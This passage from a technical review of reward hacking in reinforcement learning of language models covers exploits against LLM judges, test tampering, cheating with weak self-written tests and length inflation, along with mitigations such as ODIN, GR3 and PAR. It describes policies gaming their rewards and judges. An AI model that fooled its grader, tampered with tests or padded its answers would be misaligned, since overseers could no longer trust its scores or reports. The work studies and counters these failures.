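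The experiments used mathematics problems with known answers. An LLM judge compared each response with the correct answer and accepted or rejected it. A separate program, hidden from the policy, recorded whether the answer was right. The researchers considered 14 known kinds of exploit, such as a bare assertion that the answer is correct or text that imitates a system message. They defined onset as the point when the share of outputs that used an exploit, were wrong and passed the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

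On its own, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced these exploits in only 19 of 174,760 responses. At that rate, collecting 400 rewards for them would take more than 14,000 steps even if a judge accepted every one, and the runs lasted 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the exploits in the data for an earlier fine-tuning stage. Each exploit replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages between runs so that an exploit's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

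Small amounts of such data can also matter in practice. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026), models could either solve a numerical puzzle or tamper with the test. When 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed tampering, tampering returned and grew during reinforcement learning.

Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main runs with seven judges, and 12 of them ended in exploitation. In all 12, the exploit with the highest exposure took hold first. They then ran six more tests with only two planted exploits each, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors ranked the pair in opposite orders.

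| Prediction based on | Correct in the 12 main runs | Correct in the six further runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| How often the judge accepts the exploit | 6 | 2 |
| How often the policy produces it | 2 | 4 |

Exposure also explains why a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. One judge graded 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly and another 93.3%, but on hard problems policies exploited the first in all three runs and the second in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted two of the exploits on more than 60% of problems, far more often than the other did.

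It was harder to predict when exploitation would start than which exploit would win. In the main runs, the winning exploit had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before onset, so 400 is only a typical figure. Onset came about twice as early when exposure was twice as high. The researchers used this relation to forecast the step of onset in later runs. Every correctly predicted winner appeared within its 90% window, but the windows were wide. For one run, the forecast was step 82 with a window from 44 to 153, and the exploit appeared at step 60.

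In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the exploit that had taken over before. A different exploit replaced it, and the rule delayed the onset of exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps.

### Why hard prompts matter

Exploitation in the main runs occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The judges accepted exploits just as often on easy problems, which the original policy had solved five to seven times, so the difference must come from how much each accepted exploit changed the policy.

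In a group of eight responses with rewards of 1 or 0, of which the judge accepts a share q, GRPO gives each accepted response an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 64% of those to easy problems. An accepted response therefore had an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. If an exploit is the only accepted response in its group, its advantage is about 2.5.

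Because rejected exploits count too, an exploit gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. An exploit that the judge accepts 60% of the time does much better than the other responses on the hard problems, but slightly worse on the easy ones.

The same comparison explains why one exploit can replace another. Once most responses in the group use the first exploit, the group's average acceptance rate approaches that exploit's rate, and only an exploit that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. In three of the six runs with two planted exploits, the second later displaced the first.

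These experiments covered one small policy, 14 exploits and a judge that compared each answer with a correct one. A preference model gives a graded score instead of accepting or rejecting a response. To apply the idea to a preference model, a developer would have to estimate how much each feature raises a response's score above its group's average. Lyu and colleagues did not test that version.

### The rest of the training recipe

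A habit that is more common at the start doesn't always take over sooner. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a test that used ordinary chat prompts and a learned reward model. The researchers added a bonus of half a standard deviation whenever a response contained a particular adverb, then trained one policy that reasoned before answering and one that didn't.

| Step | Share with the adverb, no reasoning | Share with the adverb, reasoning |
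|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The reasoning policy used the word less at first but adopted it about 30 steps sooner, so counting exploits at the start is not enough to compare two policies. This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared exploits within a single run.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 325 runs on programming problems, where policies could cheat by writing their own weak tests or by memorizing the answers to visible examples. It defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses cheated. This rule can place onset much later than CHERRL's rule does. In CHERRL's format run, for example, the share of high-scoring responses with the shortcut took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

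Some policies that cheated more before training took longer to reach the 50% threshold. The starting policy only partly explained the time of onset, because changes to the training recipe shifted it even with the same starting policy.

Sampling more responses per prompt could make exploitation start earlier. Deng and colleagues explain that a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit, which training can then reinforce. The exposure formula also predicts an earlier start. If each step uses four times as many responses, it should contain four times as many rewarded exploits, so exploitation should start in fewer steps, though not necessarily after fewer total responses.

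Exploitation also began earlier when training started with easy problems than it did with many other prompt orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with cheating. This explanation would fit the results on hard mathematics problems.

The team also built a simulator, SimHack, that learns from a few small training runs how rewarded behavior on one prompt affects behavior on others. It predicted the median onset for new recipes with an average error of 11.3%. The researchers used it to select four prompt orders with late predicted onsets. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. The share of correct solutions without cheating, measured before onset, was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

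Chance also has a large effect on the onset. As a comparison for their simulator, Deng and colleagues used five real runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five others. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average, and by 45% for one recipe. One run with a countermeasure and one without it can therefore have substantially different onsets even if the countermeasure does nothing.

### Why length appears early

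These results suggest why policies learn to exploit length so quickly, but this is an inference, since none of these studies compared how soon length and a rarer exploit emerged in the same run.

An exploit that appears in 2% of responses will be present in only about 15% of groups of eight. The policy can't learn from the other 85% that the exploit raises the score. But responses to the same prompt nearly always vary in length, so if the reward model favors longer ones, the policy can learn this from almost every group, starting at the first step. It then writes more of the longer responses it already produces.

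Longer responses are often better, so length may increase as the policy improves, as CHERRL proposes for features that are common in successful answers. A policy can also add words easily, whereas the fixed format in CHERRL was hard to produce.

The available training curves fit this account. In the WorldPM run, responses reached the maximum length within a few steps. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), length rose throughout GRPO training against a preference reward, and the average response on one benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

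Steady growth in response length, however, makes the onset harder to define. The policy may start to follow the length preference at the first step, while its answers are still improving, and the length curve doesn't show when the extra words stop helping.

### What counts as a useful delay

A countermeasure can delay the onset of reward hacking without improving the final model. To judge a reported delay, a developer needs to know the onset with and without the countermeasure, the unit of measurement, whether the peak gold reward rose, and whether reward hacking still occurred later. The invented results below show why these details matter.

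| Run | Onset, in steps | Onset, in nats | Peak gold reward | Hacking by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 200 | 10 | 60 | yes |
| Policy changes half as fast | 400 | 10 | 60 | yes |
| More accurate reward model | 300 | 20 | 68 | yes |
| Exploit removed | none seen | none seen | 70 | no |

Halving the speed of training doubles the number of steps before exploitation starts, but the policy reaches no greater KL divergence by then and is no better. The more accurate reward model delays the onset by fewer steps, but it allows twice the KL divergence and produces a better policy. Sample counts, such as the delay from 3,000 to 4,000 samples that Zhang and colleagues report for one of their rewards, also need to be read alongside a measure of quality.

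A policy that starts exploiting the score earlier can still reach a better result. In the story-writing experiments with reasoning judges, the largest policy's gold rating was the first to decline, but it also reached the highest peak. A developer who stopped each run at its peak would have preferred that policy.

The last row of the table could describe either prevention or a long delay, because a run without reward hacking shows only that hacking didn't start before training ended. CHERRL interprets its own two runs without hacking this way, and predicts that the policy would have found the planted bias with much longer training.

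## Removing length from the reward

Length is easier to correct for than most exploits, because a program can count tokens exactly. Some methods remove the preference for length from the reward model before the policy trains on it, while others adjust the reward during that training. Singhal and colleagues had limited success with both approaches in 2023. Newer methods control length much better, but it is less certain that they also delay the fall in true quality.

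### Separate scores for length and quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two outputs, called heads, instead of one. The quality head produces a score r_Q and the length head a score r_L. While the reward model trains, the sum of the two scores has to predict the labelers' choices:

ranking loss = −log σ([r_Q(chosen) + r_L(chosen)] − [r_Q(rejected) + r_L(rejected)]).

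This loss doesn't determine which head learns what, so a second loss assigns the roles:

length loss = |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length).

Here corr is the correlation coefficient over a batch of responses. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head's score is uncorrelated with length and the length head's score is perfectly correlated with it. A third loss, |W_Q · W_L|, pushes the weights of the two heads to be orthogonal, so that they use different features of the network's internal state. The researchers normalize the weights because a quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both extra losses without measuring anything.

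They then discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone. The length head is useful because longer answers do win more often in the data. The score has to reflect this to fit the labels, and the length head can do this without the quality head.

Chen and colleagues trained the reward model on about 22,000 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and rated. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The improvement looks smaller when the pairs are split by which answer the labelers preferred.

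| Labelers preferred | Accuracy, ordinary reward model | Accuracy, ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| The longer answer (66% of pairs) | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| The shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

These figures imply that ODIN still picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for the labelers.

A reward model can prefer the longer of two answers to the same prompt even when the correlation between length and score is near zero, because the correlation pools answers to different prompts. Suppose the answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 tokens and score 1.0 and 2.0, while the answers to another have 300 and 400 tokens and score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation across all four is zero, but the longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so it would still reward length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues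 (2026) give a similar warning in *One Bias After Another* about corrections that developers apply to finished reward models.

ODIN nevertheless produced better policies. GPT-4 judged the answers and might favor long ones, so Chen and colleagues compared the best result each method achieved at a given average length. ODIN's policies did better at every length from 210 tokens up, under two reinforcement learning algorithms. Policies trained with the ordinary reward model did worse even though their runs were tuned more and could also use a length penalty and a cap on the reward. In a small study, eight college students also preferred ODIN's answers to others of similar length.

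### Fitting the bias as a curve

ODIN's length loss measures only how closely the score follows a straight line in length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a curve instead. They first train an ordinary reward model, including its length bias. A small second network then sees nothing but the length of each response and learns to predict the reward model's score from it. Finally, the reward model trains further on

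loss = Bradley-Terry loss + |corr(score, score predicted from length)|.

The method trains the reward model until its scores no longer follow the curve, rather than subtracting the curve from the scores. The two networks take turns training so that the curve is updated as the scores change.

On conversations from Anthropic's public dataset, the fitted score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, it changed much less with length and sometimes fell slightly. A straight-line correction would therefore subtract too little from short answers or too much from long ones.

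The table gives results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The win rate comes from using each reward model to choose the best of eight answers. GPT-4 compared the chosen answers with the starting model's, and the benchmark adjusted GPT-4's judgments for length.

| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
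| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 144 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 115 |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 |

The fitted curve gave the most even accuracy and the highest win rate. But choosing the best of eight answers is very light optimization, about 1.2 nats of KL divergence. Zhao and colleagues also tested DPO, with similar results, but did not run reinforcement learning because of its cost, so their results don't show how the corrected reward model would hold up when a policy is continually optimized against it.

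### Causal regularization

Ideally, changing only a response's length would leave its score unchanged. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this counterfactual invariance in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. Training for it directly would require pairs of responses that differ only in length, which are very hard to write when, for example, one has 100 tokens and the other 50. They instead require the score to be statistically independent of length, a weaker condition that any invariant score must meet under their causal assumptions.

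One method for making the reward independent of length sorts responses into bins by length and adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss whenever the distribution of scores differs between bins. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions, so it can detect nonlinear as well as linear relationships between length and score.

A second version applies the penalty separately to the chosen and the rejected responses, which allows more legitimate length. If longer answers win more often because they are better, they can still score higher on average, as long as length makes no difference to the score among the chosen responses or among the rejected ones.

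In PPO training that started from an 8-billion-parameter model, both versions gave better win rates at a given length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Stronger regularization also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. However, the researchers acknowledge that a score can be independent of length across a dataset and still change when someone pads a particular answer.

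### Subtracting a fixed penalty

The simplest correction leaves the reward model alone and trains the policy on

training reward = r − λ · length,

where λ is the price of one token. The price is the same for useful tokens and padding, which makes it hard to set. The invented example below compares three answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Tokens | Score r | Reward, λ = 0.004 | Reward, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
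| Poor and short | 50 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Good | 400 | 3.0 | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| Good, then padded | 800 | 5.5 | 2.3 | −2.5 |

With the lower penalty, the padded answer still scores highest. With the higher penalty, the short, poor answer beats the good one by 1.5 points. No value of λ ranks the good answer first, because it beats the padded answer only if λ is above 2.5/400, or about 0.0063, and beats the short answer only if λ is below 2.0/350, or about 0.0057. A suitable λ would exist if padding earned less reward, as it would on the flat part of Zhao and colleagues' curve.

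The influence of a length penalty is harder to control in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers. When the answers are about equally good, this division gives even a small penalty full weight, and the policy can improve its reward just by writing less. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that answers quickly became shorter and the task reward suffered at every penalty strength tested.

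Chen and colleagues found that a fixed penalty on length, when tuned, improved the win rate at a given length, but by less than ODIN did.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR3, which divides the reward by a factor that grows with length:

new reward = R / (1 + α · length / average length in the group).

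R is the original reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps about 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps about 60%.

The researchers prefer this to subtraction because the incentive to shorten an answer grows with the answer's quality. If R is 0, shortening the answer gains nothing. If R is 0.9, cutting it from twice the average length to the average raises the new reward from 0.54 to 0.68. Comparing each answer with its group's average also allows long answers to prompts that need them, whereas a fixed penalty per token treats all prompts alike.

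Multiplication wouldn't work on a raw Bradley-Terry score, which can be negative. A score of −2 would become −1.5 at average length and −1.2 at twice that length, so the longer answer would come out ahead. In the chat experiments, the researchers first converted the score to the required scale with

R = σ(score of the answer − score of a reference answer).

α is set to the largest value at which an answer with the group's best reward and average length almost never gets a negative advantage. This does not protect good answers that are longer than average. If nearly every answer in a group earns the top reward, the longer ones get negative advantages no matter how small α is.

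*Think Twice* (2026), a report on the language model Metis-1.6, describes the same problem with a different rule. Correct answers earned 1 if they were no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 if they were longer, while wrong answers earned 0. If half of the correct answers earn the full reward, training discourages the longer correct answers once more than two thirds of attempts are correct.

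The chat experiments trained two Qwen3 models using GRPO for 400 steps, with and without GR3. Arena-Hard-Auto compares answers without adjusting for length, while the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for it.

| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| with GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
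| with GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| with GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| with GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

On the larger model, GR3 kept the average length on Arena-Hard-Auto almost unchanged, at 1,178 tokens, and raised the score from 77.2 to 92.8. The smaller model is more informative about reward hacking, because plain GRPO raised its Arena-Hard-Auto score by 19 points but lowered its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score by 6, whereas GR3 improved both. This suggests that GR3 prevented a real loss of quality. But the scores are only for the trained models, so they don't show whether quality had peaked earlier or would have fallen later.

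The chat runs used an α of only 0.00133, so doubling an answer from the average length lowers its reward by at most about 0.0013. The shape of σ may explain how such a small penalty could work. When an answer scores level with the reference, one more point of score raises R by 0.23, and the length penalty is negligible. When it is seven points ahead, one more point adds only 0.0006, less than the penalty for doubling the length. The penalty would then matter mainly once answers score far above the reference. That would fit the training curves, in which length first grew under GR3 and later shrank.

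### The same decline without a reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to correct. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that these methods also overoptimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method, they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

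The win rate generally rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the results well when the win rate replaced the gold reward. Under looser constraints, quality often peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. The largest model trained with IPO, however, showed little or no decline.

The researchers then added a length correction to DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The corrected policy did better once the win rate was adjusted for length, but its quality still rose and then fell. It did worse than the uncorrected policy at small KL divergences, and the researchers suspect that the correction may have made overoptimization worse. This is a fairly direct test of whether removing length delays the decline, but it covers only one correction on one summarization task, and DPO doesn't sample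 new answers during training as GRPO does.

### Length can carry real quality

A correction can also remove too much of length's influence on the reward. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the right amount of influence depends on the prompt. People who ask for an explanation in simple terms often want detail, while people who ask a narrow factual question want a direct answer.

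They compared several reward models on WebGPT and then used each to train a policy with PPO. GPT-4o judged the policies against one trained on the ordinary reward model.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Average tokens after PPO | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 261 | – | – |
| Data balanced by length | 59.1% | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Length weight set by the prompt | 63.2% | 228 | 37% | 28% |

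ODIN shortened the answers without improving them overall. It lost 40% to 26% on prompts that Bu and colleagues classed as length-sensitive and won 30% to 22% on the others. Their method, in the last row, keeps ODIN's length head and adds a third head that uses the prompt to set how much the length score counts. It did better than the ordinary reward model on both kinds of prompt.

The classification is crude because it depends on the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers in the data. One labeler's preference for a longer answer doesn't prove that the prompt needed one. GPT-4o may also have favored long answers, which would count against ODIN.

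Fein and colleagues tested for overcorrection using elementary math problems, where correctness is known. They collected correct answers of about 170 words and incorrect answers of about 180, and had a language model expand the correct ones to about 480 words. A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer at either length. An older reward model favored wordy answers, but several leading newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the length preference, were biased against them and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

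To correct a finished reward model in either direction, Fein and colleagues find the average difference between its internal states for wordy and concise correct answers. They scale this difference to a direction p of length 1 and remove it from the internal state h of every new response:

corrected state = h − (p · h)p.

This reduced the bias without lowering accuracy on concise answers. It was less effective against sycophancy, which a single direction doesn't capture well.

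### Exploits that replace length

If a policy can no longer raise its score by writing more, it may turn to something else the reward model overrates. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with a fixed penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps on

training reward = r − λ · tokens / 100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs at each setting.

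The penalty shortened the answers. But the policy also expressed too much confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that it answered in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both problems.

Reward models' bias against expressed uncertainty may help explain this. When Fein and colleagues added an expression of doubt to correct answers, reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. Leaving out such expressions also shortens the answer, so a length penalty strengthens an existing incentive to omit them. The penalties were also severe, and milder ones might do less damage. At λ = 4, an answer needed a four-point advantage to justify another 100 tokens, which corresponds to a 98% chance of being preferred on the Bradley-Terry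 scale.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere or lowers true quality, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. Two reward models can agree on all those responses and still differ on the text that a policy writes after training against them. The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend optimizing at least two policies against the corrected reward, then measuring correctness along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

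Correcting a reward for length may not remove its length preference. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained four policies on scores from a critic network that favored short responses, with increasingly strong corrections for this bias. Response length changed by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%, so the full correction turned a drift toward short answers into a drift about as large toward long ones. After the full correction, longer responses still tended to score lower among correct answers and higher among incorrect ones.

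Removing length may not be necessary if the reward can change along with the policy. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the reward came from a network that learned to tell the policy's responses from those of human experts. When this network was frozen, the policy exploited length and its responses grew. When the network was instead refitted throughout training to the policy's latest responses, the final gap between the policy's response lengths and the experts' was five to seven times smaller, even though the reward could still take length into account.

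## Scoring against a reference answer

Correcting for length removes one known flaw from the reward. Scoring each response against a reference answer (a fixed response to the same prompt) can limit how much the policy gains from any flaw, including unidentified ones. Developers do this in several ways, one of which has no effect on GRPO.

### Four rewards from one score

Suppose a reward model gives a response the score r(y) and the reference answer the score r(ref). A developer can train the policy on any of these rewards:

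- the raw score, r(y)
- the difference, r(y) − r(ref)
- the win probability, σ(r(y) − r(ref)), which is the Bradley-Terry estimate of how often labelers would prefer the response to the reference
- a binary reward, which is 1 if the response scores higher than the reference and 0 otherwise

The table shows all four for a reference answer with a score of 1.

| Raw score | Difference | Win probability | Binary reward |
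|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 0.119 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.982 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.998 | 1 |

Under GRPO, the difference trains exactly the same policy as the raw score. Every response to a prompt has the same r(ref) subtracted from its score, so the reference disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean:

(rᵢ − r_ref) − (r̄ − r_ref) = rᵢ − r̄.

The group's standard deviation also stays the same, and averaging over several references changes nothing. The difference may be more useful in PPO, because the extra network that predicts the reward no longer has to learn each prompt's typical score. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier method that used the difference this way.

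Using the win probability instead of the raw score can change the result because σ flattens out. If a response's lead over the reference grows from 4 points to 6, the win probability rises by only about 0.016. If a response that was 2 points behind draws level, the win probability rises by 0.38, although the raw score rises by 2 in both cases. The policy therefore gains much more from fixing poor answers than from raising scores that are already high.

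The formula for the ideal policy shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two responses were equally likely before training, and one leads the reference answer by 4 points and the other by 6. When β is 0.1, the ideal policy for the raw score writes the second response about 485 million times as often as the first, compared with only 1.17 times as often under the ideal policy for the win probability. Part of this difference comes from scale, since the same KL penalty has more effect relative to a reward that can't exceed 1.

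The policy can still gain from adopting an exploit when the reward is the win probability. An exploit that scores 6 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.998, while an honest answer that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5. At the same β, the ideal policy favors the exploit by a factor of about 145. The flat part of the curve does remove most of the incentive to take an exploit further, such as by making a long answer even longer.

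### How GRPO can undo the flattening

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can stretch small gaps back to full size. The amount of stretching depends on the other responses in the group. The table compares two responses, with leads of 4 and 6 points, in three groups of four.

| Leads in the group | Gap between their advantages, raw score | Gap between their advantages, win probability |
|---|---|---|
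| −2, 0, 4, 6 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.79 | 0.88 |
| 4, 4, 6, 6 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the first group, the two weak answers keep the standard deviation large, so the policy learns mainly to avoid them. In the last group, using the win probability has no effect, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns a gap of 0.016 into the same advantages as a gap of 2. So the protection is weakest late in training, when every response scores far above the reference and reward hacking is most likely.

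*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division, rather than the subtraction of the mean, as the step that changes what GRPO optimizes. Without the division, advantages in the last group would be only about ±0.008, and training on such prompts would nearly stop.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested removing the division when the reward is a raw Bradley-Terry score. They were concerned that the division amplifies noise when the answers are about equally good. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chat prompts, removing the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6% and the win rate on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with a reward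 of 0 or 1. They did not combine this change with a reference answer, but the arithmetic above suggests that the two should work well together.

### Binary rewards need a reference of the right strength

A binary reward limits the benefit of a larger lead more than the win probability does, because a response that beats the reference by 6 points gets the same reward as one that beats it by 0.1. Once a response beats the reference, the policy gains nothing more from extra length or any other exploit.

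The division by the standard deviation is also less of a problem. In a group of eight with at least one win and one loss, the standard deviation varies by a factor of only about 1.5, from a seven-to-one split to an even one. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains language models to recommend products and other items, contrasts this with fractional rewards, where the same division can greatly magnify a tiny difference. A weakness of binary rewards is that two responses that score just above and just below the reference get opposite rewards, even if the difference between them is only noise.

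The larger problem is that a group in which every response wins leaves the policy unchanged. Its rewards have a standard deviation of zero, so the normalized advantage is undefined, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out. If each response beats the reference 50% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight consist entirely of wins. The share rises to 43% at a win rate of 90% and to 92% at 99%.

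A weak reference stops training early, which limits reward hacking but leaves the policy little better than the reference. If the reference is so strong that honest responses never beat it but an exploit sometimes does, only the exploit earns a reward. Ideally, the policy beats the reference about half the time, so the reference has to become stronger as the policy improves.

Zhang and colleagues took this into account when they prepared the training data for Echo-N1, their companionship model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote replies at different quality levels for each conversation, and the team used those rated 3 out of 5 as references. They also sampled several replies from the policy before training and discarded conversations in which the policy already did consistently well against the reference.

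### The delay in the Echo-N1 experiments

The same team tested whether a reference answer delays reward hacking. In the run described earlier, they trained a policy on WorldPM's raw score, and the responses quickly grew to the maximum length. In a second run, they trained on WorldPM's predicted probability that the response was better than a fixed reference answer. The references were the high-scoring chosen answers from their preference data.

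Reward hacking began at around 3,000 samples without a reference answer and around 4,000 with one. The reward also rose more smoothly with the reference. Replacing the probability with a binary reward delayed the onset further, though the team doesn't say by how much. The reference answer did not prevent reward hacking with either type of reward.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reference keeps the policy in a useful range, because the policy must beat a solid answer to get a higher reward. The algebra supports a narrower explanation for a scalar reward model such as WorldPM, which scores each response separately. Subtracting the reference's score could not have changed training by itself, so the benefit must have come from the flattening, with the reference determining where the curve becomes flat for each prompt.

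A delay of a third is also hard to interpret. The team does not report how many times it repeated each run or what rule it used to date the onset, and other researchers have found large differences between repeated runs of the same recipe. The team also does not compare the policies' peak quality, so the reference answer may have slowed training without producing a better model.

In the team's own test of empathy, the final Echo-N1 model succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations with people in distress, while the model it was built on succeeded in none. But its training also used the generative judge and the reward for sounding human, so the result doesn't show how much the reference answers helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the reference answers used in training, also judged the progress of these conversations.

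### Flattening the reward under PPO

Fu and colleagues provide much more evidence on the win probability, mostly under PPO. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), samples reference answers from the starting model and averages the win probability over them. They used ten references per prompt by default, but a single reference worked about as well.

Their main experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on general instructions. The table shows its length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval after one pass through the data. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the comparisons.

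| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| ODIN's quality score | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Logarithm of a win probability | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled to its running range | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The policy trained on the raw score had collapsed. When asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, it produced a meaningless string of technical and poetic phrases. These runs tested the rewards with a very weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.005), which makes reward hacking more likely. ODIN did not prevent reward hacking here, although it had produced better policies at a given length in its own study.

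The logarithm's result suggests that flattening the reward at the top is not enough. As the lead grows from 4 to 6 points, log σ rises by 0.016, the same as σ. But log σ has no lower limit, so a very bad response can still get a very large negative reward. This method also used a stronger reference, set at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

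Fu and colleagues also trained a policy on σ(r(y)), which flattens the score but doesn't subtract a reference score, and it did substantially worse than PAR with a single reference. This makes sense because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. If the responses to one prompt all score around 6, σ(r(y)) is almost flat for them from the start, however poor they are. Subtracting the reference's score puts the early responses to every prompt on the steep part of the curve.

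When the researchers continued training for a second pass, PAR's win rate stayed high while the rescaled score's fell. They conclude that PAR delays reward hacking and gives developers more time to stop training safely. The reward curve also leveled off while the win rate was still high, which could signal when to stop. But they acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. A developer who could already identify the best moment to stop would gain little from it.

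In their data, the reward model's predicted win probability tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 0.8, but less closely above that. A response reaches 0.8 by scoring only 1.4 points above the reference answer. A larger lead can still add up to 0.2 to the reward, so PAR reduces but doesn't remove the policy's incentive to enter this unreliable range.

### A smaller effect under GRPO

Further tests used conversations from Anthropic's dataset, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, training on the raw score eventually reduced the win rate of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to zero, while training with PAR remained stable. PAR's benefit was smaller under GRPO.

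| Model trained with GRPO | Final win rate, raw score | Final win rate, PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 81% |

With the raw score as the reward, the Llama model's win rate reached about 68% and then fell. PAR also led to reward hacking on this model, but the decline was less severe. The Qwen model showed no sustained reward hacking with either reward, and it did slightly worse with PAR.

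Fu and colleagues suspect that an important part of PAR's advantage comes from its effect on PPO's extra network. Very large rewards make that network's predictions unstable, which destabilizes the policy. PAR avoids this by keeping rewards between 0 and 1. GRPO has no such network, and it rescales the rewards anyway. Their version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which could have undone some of PAR's flattening, but they did not test PAR without that division.

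To check the automated judge, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers from a PPO run with PAR. One preferred the trained policy's answer in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. This agreement supports the overall win rate for PAR but doesn't check the comparison between the two rewards.

### A judge that reads both answers

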